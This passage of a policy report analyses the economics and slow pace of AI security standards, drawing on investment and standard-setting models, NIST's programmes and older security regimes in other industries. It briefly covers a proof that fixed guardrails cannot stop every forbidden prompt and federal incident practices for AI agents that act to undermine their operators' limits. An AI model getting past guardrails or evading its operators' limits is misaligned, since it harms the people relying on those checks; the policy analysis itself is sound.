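By this logic, some firms should spend nothing. If vLa is 1 or less, the first dollar saves less than a dollar. This is true of a small firm with $1.5 million at stake, and of the $20 million firm if its controls are so poor that the first million lowers the chance of a breach by only about a tenth. Many controls for AI agents are new and unproven, so some firms may have sensible reasons to wait. A good standard could help them even without legal force, because a firm that knows which controls work gets more protection for its money.

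If a breach also costs other people, such as customers whose records leak, $60 million, then L = 80 for society. The best spend rises to about $5.3 million, which would cut the chance of a breach to 8%. The firm still spends $2.2 million because it doesn't bear the other $60 million in losses. This shortfall costs society as a whole, including the firm, about $3.2 million.

A mandate to spend $5.3 million would leave the firm about $1.6 million worse off than if it chose its own spending. It will comply only if it expects a larger penalty than that. If inspectors catch one offender in ten, the fine has to exceed $16 million. A purchasing condition has the same $1.6 million threshold. A firm that expects $1 million in profit from federal contracts would give them up, while a firm that expects $5 million would comply but spend no more than required.

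Liability changes L. A firm that had to pay for all the damage would choose to spend $5.3 million without being told which controls to buy, and a firm that had to pay for half of the damage to others would spend $4 million. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, used legal cases to estimate how much of the damage to others courts make firms pay for. A safe harbour can undo the effect of liability if its standard is too easy. If a $3 million programme were enough to escape liability for other people's losses, the firm would spend only $3 million.

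These figures depend heavily on *a*, which nobody has measured for most AI controls. In the example in *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a fictional company spends $4 million on a $100 million database with a 60% chance of a breach but less on one with an 80% chance, purely because of what the example assumes about how effective security spending is in each case. The basic model also covers only one firm in one period, facing an attacker who does not adapt. No company can lose more than it is worth, so for a catastrophe the gap between private and public loss could be far wider than in the example.

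### Partners and buyers

Some security depends on several firms. A developer and its cloud host both hold a model's weights, and a thief needs to get past only one of them. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* calls this the weakest-link case. If the host will spend only $2 million on security, the developer gains nothing by spending past the point where its own protection matches the host's. Reliability falls as more partners join, since each new one may have little to lose from a theft or high security costs.

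Strict liability makes one party pay for a failure however careful it was. This works badly when a system needs care from two firms, because a firm that expects full compensation from its partner has no reason to be careful. Varian showed that a negligence rule can solve this. A court or regulator sets a level of due care, and a firm that falls short pays for the failure. If one partner meets that level, the other does best by meeting it too. This is a good argument for a common baseline, even a fairly simple one, because each firm then knows what to expect of the others.

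The argument is weaker where firms' efforts add up, as when they pool research on new attacks. Varian found that in this case the firm with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and the others free ride. The cheapest way to get more research is to make the firm that can do it at the lowest cost bear the cost of failure, so imposing the same duty on every firm would waste money.

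Buyers can reward careful firms only if they can recognise them. *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) retells the economist George Akerlof's example of a town with 100 used cars for sale, 50 worth $2,000 and 50 worth $1,000. Only the sellers know which is which. Buyers might offer the average, $1,500, but nobody sells a good car at that price, so the price drops to about $1,000. For the same reason, an AI vendor that spends $5.3 million on security has trouble charging more than a rival that spends $2.2 million. A certificate would help only if careless vendors found it harder to get. That depends on how well auditors check, which controlled tests would have to measure.

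### Consensus as a contest of patience

The Gordon-Loeb calculation starts from an existing standard. *Choosing the rules for consensus standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2012) models the writing of a standard as a war of attrition, which ends when one side gives in. The working version (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) gives the mathematics.

In Farrell and Simcoe's model, two companies each sponsor a proposal and know the quality only of their own. They cannot pay each other or compromise, and neither earns anything until one concedes. Both then benefit in proportion to the quality of the adopted proposal, but the winner benefits more, perhaps because its products already fit it. Farrell and Simcoe measure this vested interest as the winner's extra share divided by the loser's share, so it equals 1 if the winner gets twice as much as the loser.

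The better proposal tends to win because its sponsor has more reason to hold out. A company that holds out and wins gets a share of the value of its own proposal, while one that concedes gets a share of the value of its rival's, however good its own was. The sponsor of the weaker proposal therefore gives in first, and the committee learns which proposal is better by waiting to see who concedes.

Delay can destroy much of a standard's value. Suppose a proposal's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and vested interest is 1. If the weaker proposal scores 0.5, waiting destroys 25% of the standard's value before its sponsor concedes. If it scores 0.9, waiting destroys 81%, even though the two proposals are then almost equally good. With a vested interest of 0.1, the second loss would be only 15%. In Simcoe's data on the Internet Engineering Task Force, vested interest is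 also associated with slower decisions. The rapid pace of AI would not fix the problem, because in the model impatient companies concede sooner but lose just as much value, as each month of delay is worse for them.

Farrell and Simcoe then add a neutral party that knows nothing about the proposals and can only end the contest by picking one at random. The table applies their equations to the same evenly spread qualities. Each score is the average quality of the chosen standard, discounted for delay. Always choosing the best proposal immediately would score 0.67.

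| Procedure | Winner gets twice the loser's share | Winner gets four times the loser's share |
|---|---|---|
| Pick at random immediately | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Let the contest run to the end | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Let it run for a while, then pick at random | 0.57 | 0.53 |

A short contest removes the worst proposals. Only decent ones are left after that, so waiting longer improves the result little. The neutral party that settles the matter could be a government agency with a hard deadline that will accept an industry agreement if one arrives in time, a group of independent voters on the committee, or a customer large enough to decide the outcome by buying.

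The model fits security standards imperfectly. It treats patience as a sign of quality, but large companies can often wait longer whatever the quality of their proposals, so their proposals may win because of the companies' size. It also assumes that both companies would rather have either proposal than none, which is reasonable for plugs and file formats. But a firm that would choose to spend $2.2 million on security may prefer no standard to one that costs $5.3 million. Its delay then saves it money and is not evidence of whose proposal is better. The model also leaves out the people who suffer breaches during the delay, which strengthens the case for a deadline.

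### Government first drafts

NIST's zero drafts could shorten the contest by reducing vested interest. NIST sells no AI products, so a draft by its staff need not favour any company's existing design. *Choosing the Rules for Formal Standardization* (Farrell, 1996) discusses starting early as one way to cut delay. Publishing a draft before companies have built products around rival designs gives them less to defend.

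But a draft alone does not break a deadlock, because companies can fight over amendments to it. The neutral party in the model matters because it can end the argument. An agency would come closer to having that power if it announced that it will use the draft in its own purchasing from a fixed date unless a consensus standard is ready first. If the committee were still deadlocked on that date, the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act's exception for cases where using a consensus standard is impractical would arguably apply.

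Farrell and Simcoe found that rivals of a predetermined standard-setter have no incentive to develop proposals, so labs may contribute fewer ideas if everyone expects the government's text to win regardless. That would be a loss, because the labs hold much of the practical knowledge about protecting frontier models. A draft that specifies the goal and the test but leaves the method open would preserve more of the competition. NIST's testing centre could also compare the methods, which should work better than picking one at random.

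### A light standard now or a deep one later

The damage a standard prevents is roughly the annual loss, times the share of that loss the standard covers, times the fraction by which it reduces the covered loss, times the years it is in force. The figures below are invented to illustrate the trade-off. The annual loss is 100 and the period is five years in both cases.

| Case | Standard | Starts | Coverage | Cut in loss | Loss avoided |
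|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss spread over many firms | Light | Year 2 | 80% | 40% | 128 |
| Loss spread over many firms | Deep | Year 4 | 30% | 80% | 48 |
| Loss in a few developers facing state attackers | Light | Year 2 | 100% | 5% | 20 |
| Loss in a few developers facing state attackers | Deep | Year 4 | 100% | 60% | 120 |

In the spread-out case, the light standard does much better, and would over a longer period too, because it avoids losses of 32 a year and the deep standard avoids only 24. The deep standard would never catch up unless it covered more than 40% of the loss. With a few developers and state attackers, the light standard's two-year head start is almost worthless because the standard barely slows attackers down.

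The 5% cut is an assumption, but Varian's version with an attacker gives a reason for it. If the attacker's costs are high relative to the prize, a modest defence makes him give up. If the prize is large enough, he keeps attacking and the defender has to make the greatest effort it can. Ordinary criminals looking for an easy target mostly fit the first case, while a government that wants a rival's model weights fits the second. A single standard for firms facing either kind of attacker is therefore likely to be too heavy for most firms or too light for the frontier developers.

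### Starting light and moving up

Introducing both standards in stages looks better still. A light standard from year 2 and a deep one from year 4 avoid 152 in the spread-out case, if the firms that adopt the deep standard already use the light one. They avoid 130 in the state-attacker case.

The gain can disappear if the light standard delays the deep one. If the light standard takes up enough of everyone's time to push the deep one back to year 5, the spread-out case still avoids 140, more than the light standard alone. But the amount avoided in the state-attacker case falls to 75, well below the 120 from working only on the deep standard, and to 20 if the deep standard never arrives. For frontier developers, a light standard is worth having only if it hardly delays the deep one.

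Firms may also get stuck at the lowest level of a rating scheme. Japan's economy ministry (METI) is creating one in which three stars require a self-declaration confirmed by a security expert, four require outside certification, and five are for fields such as defence. *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) extends the Gordon-Loeb model to include the sales that each rating brings. In its simulation, a firm seeks three stars once the scheme has spread to about 11% of the market, because staying out would lose it customers, but four stars become worthwhile only at 66%.

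Kanai and Matsuura then cut the cost of three stars from 60,000 to 50,000 and changed nothing else. Firms joined sooner, but none moved up to four stars, even when the whole market used the scheme. The fourth star had become more expensive by comparison, and three stars were already enough to keep a firm in business. They warn that firms could likewise stop at whatever minimum a legal mandate sets.

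The result is close, though. By their figures, four stars would bring a firm about 24,400 in extra sales and avoided losses, against an extra cost of 25,000, so a slightly bigger market for four-star firms would be enough to start firms moving up again. Their model also assumes that a cheaper entry level is a weaker one, so a subsidy that covered part of the cost without loosening the requirements would do better than the simulation suggests. For the upper levels, they think subsidies matter less than demand from customers who insist on the higher rating, which a government can create by reserving its sensitive contracts for firms that have it.

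Lock-in can also keep a whole industry on its existing standard. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, note that firms favour standards that preserve their existing investments. They also describe the long dispute over the QWERTY keyboard, which many economists cite as an inferior design that won because it came early. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis reject that evidence and argue that markets usually switch when the benefits exceed the cost of switching. Even if they are right about keyboards, their argument is harder to apply to security, because much of the benefit of a stronger standard goes to outsiders, while firms and auditors pay to replace their certificates, training and contract terms. An industry may therefore keep a weak standard even when replacing it would benefit society more than it costs.

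### The limits of fixed safeguards

A standard can also become less effective without any change to its text, because attackers learn. If the light standard's 40% cut halved every year, the standard would avoid 60 in the spread-out case instead of 128. The mathematical proof that NIST announced in June 2026 is a reason to expect something like this.

Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, considers attacks made through text prompts and guardrails that work by computation in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025). He treats a guardrail as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. The set of forbidden prompts is infinite, since anyone can make a longer one by adding harmless words to the front of an old one.

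The argument follows a version of Gödel's theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Let n be a large number, and consider the statement "every program that prints this prompt is longer than n". Only finitely many programs are of length n or less, and each prints at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. Suppose the checker could confirm it for one of them. Someone could then write a program that goes through every prompt and every proof until the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some prompt, and prints that prompt. Only the number n in this program gets longer as n grows, and writing down a million takes about 20 bits, so for large n the program would be shorter than n. It would then have printed a prompt that only programs longer than n can print, which is impossible. So the checker can never confirm the statement for any of these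 prompts, although it is true.

Vassilev concludes that some prompts will get past any fixed set of guardrails, but the proof alone does not support this. The statement that the checker cannot confirm is about the length of programs, while a guardrail has to decide whether a prompt is forbidden. A guardrail that refused every prompt would never let an attack through, though nobody would use it. Real systems also limit the length of prompts, so in principle someone could check them all. Vassilev replies that there are not enough resources on Earth to do it.

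*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a more exact result for agents that run code. It proves that if a class of dangerous programs is defined by what the programs do, no guardrail can block all of them and let every other program through. No finite blacklist can even block the whole class. A guardrail can still stop every dangerous program if it also stops some harmless ones, as tight limits on an agent's access do.

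NIST's advice is to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails against them and prepare to recover quickly when one succeeds. The theorem does not prove that this works, since every updated set of guardrails is another fixed set, and Vassilev counts monitoring as a guardrail. His case is practical. The proof does not show attackers how to find a prompt that works, and each update may break the prompts they already have. As NIST reported, he wants finding new exploits to cost more than attackers can afford, which is also when Varian's attacker gives up. Neither proof establishes how rare such prompts are or how much one costs to find. Only repeated attacks on real systems can measure that, and the answer will differ between a teenager and a foreign intelligence service.

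## The record of standards bodies: how long AI standards take

If committees of rivals behave as in a war of attrition, their standards should take longer than texts that one agency writes to a deadline. Publication dates allow a rough check. This table measures the time from the first formal public step toward a document to its final text.

| Document | Who had to agree | First step | First full public draft | Final text | Months to final |
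|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST alone | July 2021 | March 2022 | January 2023 | 18 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | National members of ISO and IEC | 2020 | Late 2022 | December 2023 | About 40 |
| SP 800-53 overlays for AI | NIST alone | August 2025 | None by 20 October 2026 | None | 14 and counting |
| European harmonised AI standards | National members of the European bodies CEN and CENELEC | May 2023 | October 2025 (first of a set) | Planned for late 2026 | About 43 on that plan |
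| Post-quantum cryptography | NIST alone, after a public contest | December 2016 | August 2023 | August 2024 | 92 |

NIST finished the AI Risk Management Framework fastest. Nobody else had to vote on it, and Congress had given the agency two years from January 2021, a deadline it missed by less than four weeks. The framework also lets readers choose their own safeguards, so companies had little to dispute.

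In May 2023 the European Commission requested standards, due by April 2025, that were meant to turn the duties in the EU's AI Act into technical requirements. Most were still unfinished in October 2025, when CEN and CENELEC let small groups of experts complete the most delayed drafts and allowed a draft to skip its final formal vote if it had already passed an earlier one. A month later the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, by up to 16 months in most cases, partly because the standards weren't ready. Companies that disliked those rules therefore had little reason to speed up work on the standards.

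The standards for post-quantum cryptography, which protects data against future quantum computers, took longest even though NIST made the final decision. The agency invited cryptographers around the world to submit algorithms and then to attack each other's. This took most of the 92 months but produced evidence about which algorithms were secure. In February 2022 the cryptographer Ward Beullens showed that a weekend of computing on a laptop could recover a secret key from Rainbow, one of the finalists. That summer Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke the weakest version of SIKE, another surviving candidate, in about an hour on a single processor core. A quicker contest might have standardised either algorithm. Consultation on the AI documents has mostly collected opinions on wording and scope, so an extra year of it adds much less evidence that the safeguards work.

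NIST has missed its own target for the overlays, and that delay is harder to excuse. The January outline, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), asked readers what to change, including which controls to add. Comments received by 13 February could shape the first public draft, but eight months later NIST had still not published it.

NIST's profile for using its Cybersecurity Framework with AI has been similarly delayed. A 45-day comment period on the preliminary draft ended in January 2026, and in August NIST still listed the profile as a draft. That month it also published *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop #1* by Megas, Patrick and Snyder (2026), seven months after it had held the second workshop. In both projects the public had five to seven weeks to comment, and most of the time passed afterwards, while NIST staff worked on the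 text. Shorter comment periods would therefore save very little time.

### Commercial conflict at the IETF

The economist Timothy Simcoe tested how commercial conflict affects real committees in *Standard Setting Committees* (2012). He used records from 1993 to 2003 from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that writes many of the internet's technical rules. The IETF keeps its drafts and mailing lists public, so an outsider can date each proposal and see who argued about it.

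Simcoe measured the delay between a proposal's first draft and its publication. For a typical standard, this delay grew over the decade from under a year to more than two years. In the same years the internet turned from a research network into a business. Simcoe measured how commercial each working group had become with a "suit-to-beard ratio", which compared the number of company email addresses on its mailing list with the number from universities and other non-commercial bodies.

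Simcoe found that IETF working groups with more corporate participants took longer over standards but showed no comparable delay on informational and experimental documents. Those documents go through much the same technical review but do not commit the industry to a design, so companies have less to gain by holding out. If standards were delayed only because companies are drawn to difficult problems, which take longer anyway, both kinds of document should have slowed down.

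Simcoe's study is still observational. Email addresses are a crude measure of commercial interest, and a group's standards may be more complicated than its informational documents in ways that Simcoe couldn't measure. Like the war-of-attrition model, the finding also applies better to a protocol for identifying AI agents, where every product has to work with the same design, than to a management standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, which lets each company keep its own technology.

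### NIST's zero drafts

NIST launched the zero drafts pilot in March 2025 after hearing complaints that AI standards took too long and that too few kinds of experts helped write them. NIST first asks the public which topics to take up and how to define them. For each chosen topic, it publishes a concept paper or outline, collects comments, writes a full draft, and revises it over further rounds before handing it to a standards body.

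According to *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a presentation by Dunietz, who heads NIST's AI standards group, the agency took up two of the four topics it offered: documentation of AI datasets and models, and testing of AI systems. The other two were methods for labelling synthetic content and a common vocabulary for the parts of an AI system. NIST also adjusted its choice to avoid overlap with existing standards projects. That was sensible for a pilot, but it means the pilot provides little evidence on whether a government draft can resolve a dispute between rival proposals.

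NIST's *Outline* (2025), published in July, set 12 September as the deadline for comments that would shape the first full draft. As of 30 July 2026, more than ten months after that deadline, the project still had only an outline for testing.

The subject itself probably explains some of the wait. NIST considers the field too unsettled to standardise particular testing methods, so it plans a general framework that helps an organisation choose its tests, without technical detail on each method. The standard won't specify, for example, how many attacks an agent should withstand. The outline warns that results from complex AI systems will often be probabilities, that they can go out of date as a system or its surroundings change, and that some properties cannot be evaluated as rigorously as a high-assurance check would need. NIST was more cautious than the stakeholders it consulted, who had put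 testing methods among the topics ready for standards.

Documentation moved faster. In July 2026, 16 months after the launch, NIST released a full draft with templates for describing datasets and models, and it accepted comments until 16 September. The next version may be the last before NIST submits it to a standards body. Later comments could still inform what NIST contributes after that body takes over, according to *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates the country's private standards bodies.

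The slow part begins when the draft goes to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. Under NIST's outline for the testing draft, INCITS/AI then has to propose the draft as a project, SC 42 has to accept it, and the usual negotiations follow. From then on, NIST will have no more influence than any other contributor. ISO gives its projects 18, 24 or 36 months. If the documentation draft enters at the start of 2027 and takes 18 months, the standard will appear in mid-2028, about 40 months after the pilot began. ISO/IEC 42001 took about as long without a zero draft.

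Later drafts won't need the pilot's set-up work, and the committee may need fewer meetings if it starts from a finished text. Dunietz presented faster development as something still to be seen. The pilot has already let people without a committee seat comment on a draft standard, by email or at listening sessions that any organisation can host. It has not yet sped up an AI security standard, because neither of its topics is AI security.

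### Five months from workshop to guidance

NIST can move much faster when it publishes advice itself. On 14 May 2026 it held a workshop on managing AI incidents, and on 16 October it published voluntary incident practices written with NSA and CISA. These cover cases in which a developer is training or testing an AI agent and the agent acts without instruction in ways that undermine its operator's limits. ExecutiveGov lists the five phases as preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. A developer would watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that the agent is contained before letting it resume work, and notify the government.

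Five months is the shortest way to count, because it starts at the workshop. The White House's AI Action Plan had told NIST to bring AI into incident response in July 2025, ten months before the workshop and 15 months before the guidance. The drafting also had a head start, because the guidance adapted NIST's existing guide to computer security incidents and drew on CAISI's experience of testing frontier models.

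They seem to have saved time by leaving out a public comment period on the text. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and civil society came to the workshop, but the feedback on the document came from a task group on agents in NIST's AI consortium. MeriTalk describes that group as a forum for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents. These organisations know the subject best, but they are also the ones expected to shut agents down and report to the government under the guidance. NIST published its report on the workshop on 2 November, 17 days after the guidance, so outsiders could not check whether the guidance followed the workshop's advice until the text was final.

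The October practices also cover a narrow subject. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for the workshop, divides AI incidents into attacks on AI systems, such as model theft, and harm that AI systems cause through misuse or malfunction. The practices deal with one part of the second group, and only a few companies train agents of this kind. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports wider problems that participants raised. Ordinary monitoring tools may miss a prompt injection, isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can reach many services, and investigators may be unable to reproduce what a model did. Most organisations would look for help with these problems in the general guide, SP 800-61. NIST plans to update it, with one part on attacks and possibly another on misuse and malfunction, but has not set a date.

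### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST's broadest standards programme also concerns agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, released on 17 February 2026, names three areas of work: helping industry develop standards and the United States lead in international bodies, supporting open-source agent protocols, and researching agent security and identity. NIST promised guidelines and other results "in the months ahead".

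The request for information on agent security and the concept paper on agent identity both came out before the launch, so some of the work was already under way. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) told its clients that comments on the concept paper were due on 2 April and that NIST would hold listening sessions with the finance, health care and education sectors the same month. Organisations had to apply by 20 March, about a month after the launch, to take part in the sessions.

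By early December, the main public results on agents were the October principles for agent identity and the November draft taxonomy of attacks. Both are research or advice. The initiative has not yet produced a consensus standard, which is unsurprising after less than ten months, given how long ISO/IEC 42001 took to develop.

Companies have not waited for a formal standard. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to tools and data, in November 2024, and its main competitors supported it within about a year, the fastest adoption of any document in this section. Anthropic could publish the design without anybody's agreement, and others adopted it because it was useful and open. The rapid adoption also spread a security gap, because the first version had no standard way for a server to check what a user or agent was allowed to do. The developers added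 one in March 2025, after people had already built many servers without it.

### Money and staff

The long waits between the end of a comment period and the next draft suggest that NIST lacks people to write drafts. Its AI budget is small. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal* (2026) reports that the deal for fiscal year 2026 gave NIST about $1.8 billion, including $55 million for AI research, of which up to $10 million was for CAISI, as CAISSI was then called. The $10 million was the same as in the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

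A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously in June 2026 would double the sum to $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, but withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say exactly what the work would cost. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same committee in July that the people who can test advanced models could easily earn more in the private sector.

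The centre is usually compared with Britain's AI Security Institute. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July, reports that the institute has almost six times the centre's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November, puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one. These figures mostly measure the ability to test models. They are a weaker measure of the ability to write standards, because other parts of NIST, with their own staff, do much of that work. Those staff also work on much besides AI. NIST's *News & Updates* page for its cybersecurity programme listed 25 items between 27 July and 4 November 2026, on subjects from 5G networks to hash functions, and only three were about AI.

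CAISSI has also lost two directors this year. In April the White House removed its new director within days, and his successor left after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then. In June, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out the President's order on frontier AI, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre still wasn't publishing them and that staff had left. For assurance, the halt in publishing may matter more than the budget, since published test results would help standards writers and auditors learn which safeguards fail.

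Even so, CAISSI helped to finish the October practices while this was happening, so it could evidently work quickly on one short document that the White House had asked for. More money would probably help most with long technical texts such as the overlays. It would do little for ISO/IEC 42001 or the European standards, because national delegations spent the time reaching agreement.

### From publication to use

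A standard is useful only once organisations apply it, and that can take longer than writing it. Post-quantum cryptography is the example with the clearest dates. NIST published the main standards in August 2024. It reported that in fiscal year 2025, the first full year afterwards, its testing programme validated 1,598 implementations of cryptographic algorithms and recorded 170 validations for two of the new ones. More than 50 organisations were working with the agency on ways to make the change easier. NIST did not publish the final version of its report on the transition until 27 October 2026. The 2024 draft gave organisations until 2035 to stop using the old algorithms entirely. On that timetable, the switch will take eleven years, compared with under eight to write the standards.

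AI standards also face delays after publication. Certifiers began issuing ISO/IEC 42001 certificates in 2024, but ISO and IEC did not publish ISO/IEC 42006, the requirements for certifiers, until July 2025, 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001. A customer comparing two early certificates could not assume that both auditors were equally knowledgeable about AI or had spent a similar amount of time on the audit. In Europe, companies that follow a finished standard are legally presumed to comply with the AI Act only after the Commission has assessed the standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

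Official counts of progress tend to stop at publication. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by a Washington think tank, sorted the plan's 103 recommendations by status on 27 August 2026. Seven had a completed public output, 54 were partly done and nine were in progress. The auditors could not verify anything about the other 33 from public sources, though some of that work may be secret. The plan covers far more than standards, including power grids and exports, so the count is only a loose guide to NIST's progress.

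"Completed" here refers to an administrative output, such as a published document or a procurement programme. The audit found the strongest record where an agency could satisfy a recommendation by producing such an output. It found much less evidence that anybody had trained workers, delivered infrastructure or bought better systems as a result. Similarly, the public record did not show how other agencies used CAISI's published evaluations of AI models.

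It is also hard to measure how long voluntary guidance takes to come into use. A developer could have applied the October practices the day they came out, but no rule requires it to say whether it did. Pillsbury expects NIST's work on agents to reach companies indirectly, through buyers' contracts and questions from financial supervisors, so it advised clients to comment on the drafts before then.

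## Comparisons of older security rules in other industries

Electric utilities, chemical plants and hospitals have already moved from voluntary security advice to rules with compliance checks, as AI companies may have to. The RAND study behind the four options for AI compares several of these regimes. Mitch and colleagues chose regimes that differ in who runs them, what they protect, whether firms must take part and how overseers check compliance. All mainly cover private organisations in the United States. The researchers also held 17 interviews between January and March 2025, mostly about which controls AI labs find hardest and where the government could help.

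The paper counts seven regimes in its text but lists eight in its selection table, because that table includes FedRAMP, which a later table leaves out. Three of the eight protect government data held by contractors and cloud companies. The other five, listed in the table below, are more informative about how rules reach a whole industry.

The study has several limits. Some federal officials declined interviews during the change of administration, and few interviewees worked at AI labs. Most importantly, the researchers had too little public data on how secure the regulated firms are to say which regime gives the best security. The histories are better evidence of how long each regime took and where it broke down.

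| Industry | What prompted the rules | Binding security rule | Time taken | Form of the rules | How overseers check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Attacks of September 2001 | Orders in February 2002, full rule in March 2009 | 5 months; 7½ years | Mixed | Resident inspectors, mock attacks |
| Chemical sites | Attacks of September 2001 | April 2007 | 5 years 7 months | 18 outcomes | Federal review of each site's plan, then inspection |
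| Electricity | Blackout of August 2003 | June 2007 | 3 years 10 months | Mostly prescriptive | Audits by an industry body under federal supervision |
| Payment cards | Card fraud in the late 1990s | December 2004 | About 5 years | Prescriptive, with alternatives allowed | Outside assessors, self-assessment, network scans |
| Health records | Act of August 1996, as records went digital | April 2005 | 8 years 8 months | Mixed | Complaints, breach reports, rare audits |

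The starting points are partly a matter of judgement. Counted from an earlier blackout in 1965, the electricity rules took more than 41 years.

### Nuclear plants, ports and chemical sites

The September 2001 attacks raised the same worry about several industries at once, which makes it easier to compare how quickly their security rules changed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) acted first. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires reactor operators to hold a licence, which the NRC can change, suspend or revoke. In February 2002 the NRC used that power to order every plant to tighten its security, without waiting for a new statute. It did not turn the orders into a full rule until 2009. That rule included detailed cybersecurity requirements, which operators had until about the end of 2017 to meet.

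Nuclear plants also get the most thorough checks of the five industries. NRC inspectors work at each plant full time, and at least every three years a team of mock attackers tries to get past the guards. The NRC uses operators' reports of performance figures and security events to direct extra inspections to plants with repeated or serious problems. The drawback is a long wait for new entrants. The NRC took almost four years to license the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, though most of that review concerned safety, not security.

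In a report quoted by the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News (2012), a House committee contrasted the port and chemical security programmes, both part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The committee noted that ships and port facilities had assessed their weaknesses and written security plans less than two years after Congress passed the port security act of 2002. By 2012, DHS had not taken any of more than 4,500 chemical sites through the whole process. The comparison is a little unfair, because writing a plan comes before getting it approved. The Coast Guard also already had officers in the ports, while DHS had to build its chemical inspectorate from nothing.

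DHS published the chemical rule in April 2007, about six months after Congress ordered it. It could move fast because the rule set 18 goals, such as securing the perimeter and deterring cyber sabotage, and let each site choose how to meet them. Approving the sites' plans took much longer, because DHS had to judge whether each site's choices were good enough. It approved the first plans in December 2012, more than five and a half years after publishing the rule.

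Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the queue a few months later. Its report, *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013), estimated that DHS would need another seven to nine years to review about 3,120 waiting plans. DHS had already spent about $442 million on the programme. In a leaked memo, the programme's director had complained that it could not hire people with the right skills, that its review process was too complicated and that it had not yet developed an inspection process.

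DHS then had its experts review different parts of a plan at the same time instead of one after another. GAO could not measure how much this sped up reviews because DHS had kept no data on the old process, but the backlog shrank. In February 2015 the Congressional Research Service still expected some sites to wait several years (*Implementation of Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)*, 2015). By July, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2015), GAO calculated that the backlog would be gone in 2016, roughly four to six years sooner than it had forecast in 2013.

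The checks remained shallow, however. When GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) came out, the programme had 136 inspectors and two cybersecurity analysts for about 3,300 sites, roughly 130 of which depended heavily on networked systems to control their chemicals or their security. Inspectors read policies, interviewed staff and toured server rooms, but they never tried to break in, for fear of disrupting a plant. They could ask for a demonstration that a control worked, but staff who thought this would violate company policy could refuse and offer documents instead. GAO had recommended in 2018 that DHS track how much the programme reduced sites' vulnerability, and DHS had not done so by April 2020.

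DHS had also not revised its guidance on the 18 goals, including the cybersecurity advice, since May 2009, although it said then that it would probably update the document periodically. In 2014, DHS staff compared the advice with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and found possible improvements, such as protecting removable media. Three of the five trade associations that GAO interviewed still found the guidance a helpful baseline, but two said their larger members had outgrown it.

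### The lapse of the chemical programme

The legal authority for the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards expired in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, as Axios' *Chemical industry scrambles amid lapse of anti-terrorism program* (2023) reported. He argued that "every company has a self-incentive to protect hazardous chemicals". He also objected that the rules duplicated other agencies' work and favoured big firms that could afford compliance officers, according to Chemistry World's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards’ expiry means rules will not be enforced*.

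The complaint about duplication has some basis. GAO's *Chemical Security* (2021) identified eight other federal programmes whose requirements or guidance matched at least half of the 18 goals, and at least 550 sites, about one in six, came under both sets of rules. The argument about incentives is weaker. A chemical company loses its own plant and stock in an attack, but its neighbours bear most of the danger. In 2025, 89 million Americans lived or worked near a high-risk site, according to GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026). In the Gordon-Loeb model, the same gap between private and public loss leads firms to underspend on security.

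CISA, which ran the programme by then, could no longer make sites report their chemicals or let inspectors in. Four months after the lapse, it estimated that 200 more sites had acquired dangerous chemicals and that 36,000 workers had not been checked against the terrorist watchlist, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Warns Congress on Chemical Industry Terror Attacks*. CISA also said the programme's effectiveness was "not up for debate", but its case would have been stronger if DHS had collected the data on vulnerability that GAO had asked for. The programme has not been restored, and CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection* attributes this largely to Paul's objection.

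### Rules that industries wrote for themselves

The 1965 blackout cut power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. Government investigators recommended voluntary reliability measures, and the utilities set up the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to write them. Utilities share power in times of stress, so one that neglects its equipment can cause its neighbours' systems to fail, but some did not fully follow the standards and NERC could not force them to. After the much larger blackout of August 2003, investigators found that companies involved had broken NERC's rules.

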